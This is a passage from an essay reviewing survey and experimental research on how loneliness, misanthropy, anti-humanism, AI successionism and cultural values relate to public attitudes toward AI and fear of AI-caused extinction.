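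The Finnish survey covered 1,226 people in May and June 2021 and 828 of them again a year later, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones as well as with other people's. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of anything that stays constant about them, such as upbringing or a permanently anxious temperament.

People whose sense of relatedness through technology grew over the year became less negative about AI (by 0.13 points for each standard deviation) and more positive (by 0.22 points). Growth in autonomy was associated with similar changes, but changes in competence had no detectable association with attitudes. Bergdahl and colleagues conclude that increases in autonomy and relatedness lead to better attitudes, but two surveys can't establish that. The needs and the attitudes changed during the same year, so either could have come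 first, or something else could have changed both. For example, somebody who buys a good smart speaker might warm to technology in general, then report both that it brings them closer to people and that AI seems less sinister than before.

General distrust of technology could explain the results of both surveys, because a person who distrusts all new technology is likely to deny that it brings people closer and also to call AI dangerous. The results fit the idea that people who get company through technology fear AI less, but they don't show that lonely people fear it more or less than anyone else.

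### Whether lonely people want AI company

Loneliness could reduce fear of AI if it made people want AI's company. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) predicted that loneliness would be the main reason people accepted an AI companion. They analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, which included three items from the UCLA loneliness scale.

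Loneliness made almost no difference to whether people would accept an AI companion. The model predicted that 86.9% of people one standard deviation below average in loneliness would accept one, compared with 87.1% of people one standard deviation above. The question's wording may partly explain this, because it described an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like a personal assistant than a friend.

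Answers to two of the other questions suggest both effects of loneliness. The same increase in loneliness raised willingness to discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot from 66.3% to 68.9%, but lowered willingness to let an AI teach one's child from 51.6% to 48.2%. Perhaps lonely people are more open to AI when they can talk to it and warier when it takes over a person's job. Both differences are small, so I would not conclude much from them.

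Optimism about one's own future mattered more, raising willingness to use a chatbot for a mental health problem from 62.1% to 72.6%. More surprisingly, anxious people were more willing than calm ones to use the chatbot and to let an AI teach their child, which doesn't fit the idea that people who are alert to threats will avoid AI. But the survey measured willingness to use AI, and none of the four questions was about catastrophe.

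Wanting company may also differ from being lonely. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people took part in a 21-day trial of a companion chatbot. Participants who wanted social connection more were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, but lonelier participants were not. Someone who has been lonely for years may have given up looking for company from people or machines.

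Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans thought chatbots hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. Young adults were largely pessimistic too. A lonely person who shares this view has a reason to dislike AI that is unrelated to a heightened sense of threat.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

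Using AI might also make people lonelier, though this section has so far treated loneliness as a fixed trait that comes before a person's view of AI. Folk and Dunn (2026) examined both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study published in Psychological Science. They surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. At each point, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, for example for conversation or advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

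Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated at the next survey. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but this didn't significantly reduce their sense of connection afterwards. They consider the broader measure more stable. If so, chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing how connected people feel overall.

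The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They controlled for life events such as a break-up or a move, but something else that happened between surveys could have made people both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

Experiments haven't confirmed that chatbots make people lonelier. The 21-day trial had no significant effect on people's social health. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation with it. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks, and the researchers found no significant effect on loneliness. This experiment compared ways of using a chatbot,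 so it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism and the size of a person's social network helped explain it.

If chatbot use does increase isolation for some people, Guingrich and Graziano's correlation has another possible explanation. Lonely people might turn to chatbots, find the company unsatisfying, and end up lonelier, with a lower opinion of AI. One of the researchers in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* calls such company a "social snack", a quick fix that does little for long-term wellbeing. On this explanation, the lonely participants' low opinion of AI would come from using it rather than from an alarm signal.

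A correlation of zero would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 60% of lonely people use a chatbot for company, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that loneliness makes people more afraid of an AI catastrophe and chatbot company makes them less afraid, so that among non-users, 40% of lonely people and 30% of everyone else fear one, while among users the figures are 20% and 10%. Then 28% of lonely people and 28% of everyone else fear a catastrophe. A single survey that didn't measure chatbot use would find no relationship, although loneliness raises fear by ten percentage points among both users and non-users.

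Adding a question about AI catastrophe to each wave of a survey like Folk and Dunn's would help separate these explanations. If loneliness makes people more alert to threats, their fear should rise after they become lonelier, even if they never talk to a chatbot. If talking to chatbots reassures people, their fear should fall after they start using one. If people are put off because they find chatbots disappointing company, their opinion of AI should get worse only after they have tried one.

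## Low regard for humanity and the wish for AI to replace it

Anti-humanism is a judgement about humanity's value, so a person can hold it and still have plenty of friends. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on other things, such as how capable the systems become, who builds them and whether anyone can control them. Anti-humanism should therefore affect how bad a catastrophe seems much more than how likely it seems. Misanthropy is less clear-cut, because a low opinion of people can also make a catastrophe seem more likely.

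### Two people who agree on the odds

Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct this century. Anna thinks extinction would be a tragedy and rates its badness at 100 out of 100. Ben thinks it would be no loss and rates it at 0. Expected value theory, a standard way to weigh uncertain outcomes, multiplies an outcome's probability by its value. Anna's expected loss is therefore 0.10 × 100 = 10 points, and Ben's is 0.10 × 0 = 0. Ben's expected loss would still be 0 if he thought extinction was 90% likely.

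Both would give the same p(doom), so a survey that asked only for that would miss how far they disagree about whether governments should spend money on preventing extinction.

Ben's position is harder to hold than the arithmetic suggests. An AI that killed everyone would kill Ben, his family and his friends, and most people who are indifferent to human extinction would presumably mind that. Any rating of extinction combines the deaths of people now alive with the loss of everyone and everything that would have come after them, and Ben may be indifferent only to the lost future.

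People also don't seem to set their priorities by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how bad it would be. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 568 Americans, some of whom took a 10-to-15-minute course in expected value reasoning and were then told to use it. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among those who took the course and 12% among those who didn't, yet both groups gave preventing extinction the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other problems. The example of Anna and Ben therefore helps show which questions a survey needs to ask, but it doesn't illustrate how people decide what to worry about.

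### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States how bad human extinction would be, a question researchers had barely studied. In their first study, of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad and 22% said it would not. Participants also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

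Participants who expected the future to be better rated extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51, and so did those who described themselves as generally optimistic (0.32). Participants were told to assume that humanity survives when answering the question about the future, so the first correlation can't simply come from people who call the future bad because they expect extinction. Because the sample was small, the true value of that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61.

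This fits poorly with the popular reading of Kotkin and Abrams. If people expect life to get worse, they think humanity has less to lose. Cultural pessimism might make an AI catastrophe seem more likely, but this evidence suggests it should also make the catastrophe seem less bad. However, the participants rated extinction in general, and the study has no separate result for AI.

Schubert and colleagues then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree. The researchers replaced peace with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify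 the cause of the deaths. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that participants would find recovery plausible.

Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

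Let *D* be the badness of everyone now alive dying, and *F* the badness of losing humanity's future. If badness rises in proportion to deaths and the survivors recover fully, the badness of the 80% catastrophe is 0.8*D* and that of extinction is *D* + *F*. Extinction is then worse than the catastrophe by 0.2*D* + *F*, which exceeds the 0.8*D* difference between the catastrophe and no catastrophe only if *F* is greater than 0.6*D*. So a person finds extinction uniquely bad if they think the lost future is more than 60% as bad as the death of everyone alive. With Parfit's original 99%, *F* would have to exceed 0.98*D*, so the 80% version makes it easier to agree with Parfit.

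Most people still disagreed. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the scenario, and the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the scenario | British adults | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe sterilises 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% |
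| As in the first row, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| As in the first row, but humanity has a utopian future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Sterilisation kills nobody, so it lowers *D*. The reminder and the utopia both raise *F*, and the utopia raises it more, because participants read that humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. All differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. Describing a utopia had much the same effect among students at the University of Oxford, raising the share from 37% to 77%.

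More people found zebra extinction uniquely bad than found human extinction uniquely bad, but this probably isn't evidence of anti-humanism. Schubert and colleagues think that people feel strongly for human victims and therefore focus on the first 80% of deaths, whereas the deaths of individual zebras move them less, so they think more about the species. If they are right, people who don't find human extinction uniquely bad are often responding out of sympathy for human beings.

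These percentages exclude anti-humanists who believe the world would be better without people. The researchers asked about the two differences only if a participant had ranked the outcomes as expected, and someone with that belief would not have. In the first British group, 44 of 257 people gave an unexpected ranking, as did 34 of 99 Oxford students. Not all of them were necessarily anti-humanists, since some may have misread the task or thought a quick end kinder than life among the ruins.

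The last group was 71 people who said their most important cause was reducing existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad when the question didn't mention utopia. These people are among the most likely to fear AI, and they place an unusually high value on humanity's future. People rarely devote themselves to preventing something they think harmless, and the study didn't ask this group about AI. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that the people most alarmed about extinction have lost faith in humanity.

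### A later replication

Coleman and colleagues repeated the question of whether extinction would be good or bad, but not Parfit's comparison. They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each survey, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Between 21% and 27% chose "neither good nor bad", an answer the earlier study had not offered, and between 7% and 9% said it would be good.

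Some of this indifference looks shallow. In 2024, 66% of participants called extinction bad, but 74% rated it above the midpoint on a badness scale from 1 to 7. At least 19 of the 251 participants must therefore have rated extinction above the midpoint without calling it bad.

Few people went further and welcomed extinction. In the 2024 survey 7% did, or about 17 people, and some of them may have been joking or clicking at random. Even if the figure is right, it limits how much anti-humanism can explain about public opinion on AI. If 7% of Americans would welcome extinction and none of them worried about AI, their attitude could lower a poll's figure for worry by at most seven percentage points. The writers who blame anti-humanism are trying to explain why people are so afraid, and this effect would make the public appear less afraid.

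Indifference might matter more for political priorities. It could help explain why, in the poll Jain reported, nearly all the voters who thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct left AI out of their top two issues. About a third of Coleman and colleagues' American participants did not call extinction bad. If indifference is equally common among the voters who left AI out, it would explain the choices of roughly a third of them. Many of the others may think healthcare and poverty are more urgent, as Coleman and colleagues' participants did when they ranked eight issues.

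A person can also value the human species apart from the happiness of its members. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that participants preferred a small but long-lasting humanity, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one. Anti-humanists do not share this preference for a longer-lasting humanity.

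For the 2026 article, Coleman and colleagues asked the same people how bad and how likely extinction was, but the article doesn't give the correlation between the two answers. Their data are public, so others could check whether people who don't think extinction is bad also think it is more likely.

### Measuring dislike of humanity

Someone who calls extinction "neither good nor bad" may have no strong feelings about people. Psychologists have measured dislike of humanity more directly, but mostly while studying other topics.

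One of them is animal rights. Faunalytics' *Misanthropy, Idealism, And Attitudes Toward Animals* summarises a 2002 study in which 154 college students answered five questions on misanthropy, ten on ethical idealism and 28 on animals. The researchers reasoned that people who dislike humans will give less weight to the benefits humans get from harming animals. They expected misanthropy to matter less among idealists, who tend not to weigh costs against benefits. As expected, misanthropes in the less idealistic half of the students gave more support to animal rights, while misanthropy made no difference among the idealists.

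Anti-humanism ought to affect views of AI by changing what a person will accept in exchange for human lives. East Carolina University's *The Animal Rights Scale* lists 28 items on animals, including one about a similar trade-off that begins "I would rather see humans die or suffer from disease". Other items are about facts, such as "Most medical research done on animals is unnecessary and invalid". Students who agreed with the moral items tended to agree with the factual ones as well. Anyone who thinks animal experiments are wrong has a reason to hope they are useless, and may come to believe it. In the same way, a person who would welcome replacement by AI might come to think it inevitable, so anti-humanism could also affect how likely people think replacement is.

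By contrast, the newer *Animal Respect and the Light Triad* (Kaliský, Kaliská and Kazáňová, 2026) found that among 294 Slovak adults, those with more faith in humanity had more respect for animals, with a correlation of 0.33. The two results may be compatible because the questionnaires differed. The newer one measured opposition to cruelty and unnecessary harm, which a kind person can oppose without giving anything up, while the older one included several items that made students choose between animals and people. A question about AI replacing humanity also forces a choice, so the older study is probably the better guide to how misanthropes would answer it.

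The Slovak study is more useful for separating misanthropy from anti-humanism. Kaliský and colleagues measured faith in humanity, roughly the belief that people are good, separately from humanism, the questionnaire's term for regard for other people's worth and dignity. A misanthrope should score low on faith in humanity but might still score high on humanism. The average participant leaned that way, scoring 3.4 out of 5 on faith in humanity and 4.0 on humanism. In a regression that included both measures, only humanism still predicted respect for animals. A survey on AI that measured misanthropy alone could miss a similar difference. However, neither measure covers the survival of the species, and the participants were a convenience sample recruited through social media and personal contacts.

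Antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, has more to do with survival, because humanity would die out if everyone acted on it. Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, asked 194 Americans how far they agreed with four antinatalist statements. Two were versions of the philosopher David Benatar's argument that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Another was the misanthropic claim that having children is wrong because humans do so much harm to one another, to animals and to the environment. The mildest was that people should not have a child if they expect its life to be miserable.

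On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 2.5 for both versions of Benatar's argument, 2.9 for the misanthropic statement and 3.2 for the mildest. Overall agreement correlated at 0.54 with depression, 0.62 with psychopathy (a tendency to low empathy and disregard for ordinary morality) and 0.49 with Machiavellianism (a tendency to cynicism and self-advancement at other people's expense). The questionnaires measured these tendencies in ordinary people and did not diagnose anybody. In a follow-up two months later with 99 of the participants, the correlations were 0.50 for psychopathy and 0.47 for Machiavellianism.

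Careless answers may have inflated these figures, since a participant who clicks "agree" on every item will score high on both psychopathy and antinatalism. The results for narcissism hint at this. Its correlation with antinatalism fell from 0.47 among all participants to 0.29 after Schönegger excluded the 82 who couldn't summarise one of the statements, and to zero in the follow-up. The correlation with psychopathy also fell, from 0.67 to 0.62 and then to 0.50, but it remained large.

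Benatar's argument sets *F* to zero, because people who never exist can't miss their lives, but it leaves *D* unchanged. Someone who is an antinatalist for Benatar's reasons would want no new people but could still be horrified by an AI that killed the existing ones. Someone who agrees with antinatalism out of callousness might not mind the lack of new people or the killing. Depression complicates this further, because it could make a person both expect the worst from AI and care less whether humanity survives.

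Branden Johnson's project in Oregon on views of extinction could connect these attitudes to AI more directly. It will use national surveys, experiments, focus groups and interviews, and the researchers will ask how people rank the danger of extinction against other global problems, such as unmet basic needs. ORI lists no results so far.

### AI successionists and their reasons

AI successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York where Sigal Samuel met some of them in September 2025. The symposium was about how to create a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American policy on AI.

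Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries it for now but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further, and have blissful experiences and forms of moral value that people can't imagine, Faggella thinks people should let it. Successionists also argue that AIs could become morally better than humans, in which case it would be wrong to hold them back or align them with human values. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, appeals instead to faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

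Successionists can draw on these reasons to answer the charge that they hold humanity in contempt. They can say that they value what is best in people, above all consciousness, and see no reason to value it only in human bodies. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for objecting when Page said that digital minds should take over. A researcher from a major AI company made a gentler argument to Samuel, saying that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing.

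*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more cautious. Its author would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, and worries that they might have no art or music. The essay does not seem contemptuous of humanity, since both concerns are about whether AI would keep things the author admires in human beings.

But the reply deals much better with the loss of humanity's future than with the deaths of living people. If conscious AIs go on to make art and discoveries, a successionist can say that *F* is small, or even that the future has improved, but *D* is unchanged. One biologist at the symposium wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A person can revere consciousness in general while caring far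 too little about the billions of conscious people who would be left behind. The argument also fails on its own terms if the AIs turn out not to be conscious, because consciousness would then be lost.

Successionists are not obviously gloomy or disappointed. Samuel describes the researcher who would accept extinction as speaking "cheerfully", and David A. Price, in an essay for the Wall Street Journal, calls people with such views the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes Price recalling that he used to divide AI leaders into optimists, who thought aligning AI with human interests would be no problem, and "doomers", who wanted to call a halt before AI killed everyone. Successionists fit neither camp, because the two camps differ over how likely disaster is, while successionists disagree with both about what would count as a disaster.

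According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price considers their view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Samuel thinks it is spreading and already highly influential. We can't tell from the symposium how common the view is, since Faggella told one speaker that the room was probably the only one in the country where most people would disagree with him.

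That speaker was Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Pope Leo took a similar position in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, warning that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity in the age of AI. Samuel's own objection is that value is always value to someone, as human beings are valuable to human beings, so it makes no sense to ask whether AI would be more valuable from the point of view of the cosmos. All three object to what AI might do because they think highly of people, as one would expect if the rival account in Compact were right.

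### What polls have asked about replacement

Nobody knows how much of the public agrees with the successionists. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, only whether people expect or fear something like it.

Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* comes closest to measuring this wish. In its survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, and 25% were not at all concerned. The unconcerned could include successionists, but they must also include people who think AI will never be able to dominate anyone. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 66% agreed that it will allow humanity to push beyond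 its current limits. A transhumanist who was delighted by these changes could agree with both statements, but Carson or the pope could also agree with the first while being appalled at the prospect.

Pollsters could distinguish these groups by asking people to rate human extinction twice, once with nothing left behind and once with flourishing, conscious AIs left behind. Successionists would rate extinction as much less bad if the AIs remained. People who want humans gone for the sake of wild nature might prefer that no AIs remained either. People who value humanity for itself would probably rate both outcomes as terrible.

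None of these studies reports a correlation between misanthropy and p(doom), so the two are just as hard to connect on present evidence. In a 2023 survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Since these figures total more than 100%, at least 5% of participants must have agreed with both statements. Some may have agreed with whatever they read. But a person could consistently hold both beliefs by expecting humans to keep control of AI and use it to kill one another. A misanthrope might arrive at a high p(doom) this way, and a follow-up question about who would be to blame for the catastrophe would help identify such people.

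## Cultural values, distrust and scepticism about technology

Two people who are equally optimistic about humanity can still disagree about a danger because they want to live in different kinds of society. The cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982), holds that people notice dangers that threaten the social order they prefer and play down dangers whose remedies would threaten it. For example, someone who believes in free markets has a motive to doubt that factories are harming the climate, because governments would restrict the factories if they were, while someone who resents the factory owners' wealth has a motive to believe it.

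Douglas and Wildavsky classified ways of life by how tightly a group binds its members ("group") and how far fixed ranks and rules govern them ("grid"). The two dimensions produce four outlooks: individualism, egalitarianism, hierarchy and fatalism. If the theory applies to AI catastrophe, individualists would tend to doubt the risk, because they dislike the regulation that would follow from taking it seriously. Egalitarians would tend to be alarmed, because they dislike the concentration of power in a few companies. Fatalism is the closest to cultural pessimism. A fatalist might expect the worst from AI and see no point in trying to prevent it.

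The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues turned the two dimensions into survey scales. People who score high on individualism think people should look after their own well-being without help or interference from society. People who score high on egalitarianism want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power. The scales don't measure fatalism separately, so studies that use them leave out the outlook most relevant to Kotkin and Abrams.

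### A survey about six uses of AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied these scales to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field. The survey also measured general risk aversion (caution about everyday risks) and techno-scepticism. The four techno-scepticism items covered whether new technology serves profit more than people, whether the respondent worries about where it is heading, whether it has become "dangerous and unmanageable", and whether it makes the respondent uncomfortable.

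Respondents said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. They answered first about AI in general and then about six uses: predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons. The students answered about all six, and each member of the public about three. Before each set of questions, they read two sentences describing a benefit and a concern.

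None of the six uses is an extinction scenario. Autonomous weapons come closest, because the description mentioned a possible "reckless arms race".

The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which works in four steps:

1. They treat each value as something they can't observe directly, and estimate it from what the answers to its four items have in common.
2. They draw arrows for the influences they think exist. Here the arrows run from values and demographic characteristics to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using or governing AI.
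3. A computer program finds the strength of each arrow, called a path coefficient, that makes the model match the pattern of correlations in the data as closely as possible.
4. They remove a set of arrows and fit the model again. If the match gets much worse, the missing arrows were probably needed.

A value can affect support directly or by changing how much benefit people see in AI. As a hypothetical example, if a rise of one standard deviation in techno-scepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived benefit raises support by 0.5, the indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. A direct effect of −0.1 would bring the total to −0.3. In the survey, the total effect of values and demographics on support for using AI was split about evenly between direct and indirect effects.

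The method can't establish the direction of causation, because a model with some of the causal links reversed may fit the data just as well. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that AI was too minor a public issue to change people's values, and they asked about values before mentioning AI. The assumption is still safe for individualism but less so for techno-scepticism, since anyone alarmed by news about AI has a new reason to agree that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable.

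The next table shows how much of the variation in the public's answers about AI in general the model explained with and without arrows from the four values.

| Answer | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| AI should be used | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9.0% | 23.5% |
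| The government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Including values roughly doubles how much the model explains about perceived benefit to oneself, and more than doubles it for the other answers except support for use. The difference for support for use is small, but values may still matter there, because perceived benefit, a strong predictor of that answer, is in both versions of the model. The researchers also advise caution about this row because the model fitted the answers on use less well.

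Individualists were more supportive of using AI and techno-sceptics less so, as one would expect. But egalitarians and risk-averse people tended to be more supportive too, although both groups are usually wary of new technologies. Among the public, egalitarianism even predicted more support for AI weapons. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have seen automated systems as a way to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, the cultural theory might still be right, but egalitarians in 2021 did not yet see AI as a threat to the society they wanted.

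Part of this may reflect some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement. The individualism and egalitarianism scales consisted only of statements that high scorers agree with, because scales that mixed positive and negative statements had proved unreliable in pilot surveys. People who agree with almost anything would therefore score high on both values, and might endorse AI as well. Consistent with this, the two values conflicted less among the public than among the students, and this difference narrowed when the researchers excluded inattentive respondents. But excluding them hardly changed most of the results, so careless agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It also can't explain the result for techno-scepticism, because agreeing with every statement would make techno-sceptics look more favourable to AI. Their real opposition may therefore be a little stronger than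 the survey found.

Perceived benefit influenced support for governance much less than support for use, while political orientation and individualism mattered more. Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. Their opposition to regulation therefore does not indicate confidence in AI. The students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation about equally.

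### Agreeable people and suspicious people

People's attitudes to AI may depend on their character as well as on the society they want. In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) developed the ATTARI-12, a questionnaire that measures general attitudes to AI with twelve statements about beliefs, feelings and intentions. The statements include "AI will make this world a better place", "I am afraid of AI" and "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI". Half are favourable to AI and half are unfavourable, so people who agree with all of them score near the middle.

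In the last of the three studies, 298 Americans completed the ATTARI-12 along with questionnaires on the five main personality traits, three "dark" traits and conspiracy mentality (the tendency to suspect that secret activities lie behind public events). The figures below come from a regression with all eleven predictors. Each figure is the change in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

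| Predictor | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.27 | Yes |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | Yes |
| Age | −0.17 | Yes |
| Openness to experience | 0.11 | No |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | No |
| Machiavellianism | 0.09 | No |
| Psychopathy | −0.05 | No |
| Narcissism | −0.05 | No |

(Conscientiousness, extraversion and gender, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.07, made no significant difference either.)

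More agreeable people liked AI more in this study. Agreeable people tend to be kind, cooperative and trusting, so agreeableness is the study's closest measure to the opposite of misanthropy. The result agrees with the British and Japanese surveys, in which people who trusted others also tended to trust AI, and is the opposite of what we would expect if misanthropes generally preferred machines.

Conspiracy mentality is a suspicion of powerful people and institutions, which is different from misanthropy. Someone who believes that an elite is plotting against ordinary citizens may think very highly of those citizens. Stein and colleagues think that trust explains both this result and the one for agreeableness, because people who can't judge a complicated technology for themselves have to rely on those who build and control it. Their measure of suspicion is also rather broad. One item is the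 statement that many important things happen "which the public is never informed about", and a person can agree with that without having a theory about secret societies.

The result for the dark traits bears only loosely on anti-humanism. Schönegger found a correlation of 0.62 between psychopathy and antinatalism, while Stein and colleagues found one of −0.12, before controls, between psychopathy and favourable attitudes to AI. Those two results are compatible with any correlation from −0.85 to 0.70 between antinatalism and attitudes to AI, so they don't show that antinatalists lack strong views on AI. The ATTARI-12 also has no item on extinction, the outcome on which callous people's views should differ most from those of others.

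### Fear of machines that surpass people

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied a topic closer to catastrophic AI risk in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*. They asked 159 Americans about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Seven items measured fear of it, including one about AI becoming uncontrollable and another that read "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality".

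Participants were somewhat afraid of the singularity, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but had a slightly favourable attitude to AI, averaging 4.8 out of 7. The correlation between the two was −0.30, so people who feared the singularity more tended to like AI less, but each measure accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

A study that measures only a general attitude to AI can't show how strongly conspiracy mentality is related to fear of the singularity. Conspiracy mentality had a correlation of −0.22 with the general attitude, even before controls. If it were related to fear of the singularity only through that attitude, its correlation with the fear would be −0.22 × −0.30, or about 0.07. The real figure could be much higher, since suspicious people may have reasons to fear uncontrollable AI that don't affect their opinion of today's products.

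Political orientation and religiosity correlated only weakly with fear of the singularity (0.11 and 0.15 respectively), and neither correlation was statistically significant in this small sample. More religious participants did expect worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21). The sample was poorly suited to testing the effect of politics because 82% of participants placed themselves between the far left and the centre, leaving few conservatives for comparison.

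Coelho and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model, in which fear of the singularity had a total effect of 0.317 on favourable attitudes to AI, implying that more fearful people liked AI more. The simple correlation of −0.30 between fear and favourable attitudes is safer to use. The model's positive estimate probably arose because fear overlapped heavily with a separate measure of feelings about the singularity, such as optimism (a correlation of −0.58). Once the model accounts for those feelings, little variation in fear remains, and the estimate of its effect becomes unreliable. A simple regression calculated from the published correlations gives fear a coefficient of about 0.05, which is practically zero.

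The study measured worldview only through politics and religiosity. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined the cultural-theory scales or the conspiracy questionnaire with a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The effect of those outlooks on p(doom) is therefore unknown, though their effect on milder opinions is fairly well documented.

### Broad values and opinions of technology

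The largest study of broad values is *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which uses provisional data from the World Values Survey. Of 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, 33,803 gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. That question is broader than whether a person would use AI, but it isn't about catastrophe. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of abundance could answer either way.

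Flanders and Nungsari first sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The most favourable group was the "secular private-choice individualists", 62.2% of whom thought AI was good for humanity. The least favourable was the "religious social traditionalists", at 49.1%. But three other religious groups were above 60%, and the most secular and liberal group was at only 54.1%, so the results do not consistently support the familiar idea that traditional people dislike new technology. The profiles explained 0.7% of the variation in opinion, which means that knowing a person's group is little help in guessing what they think of AI.

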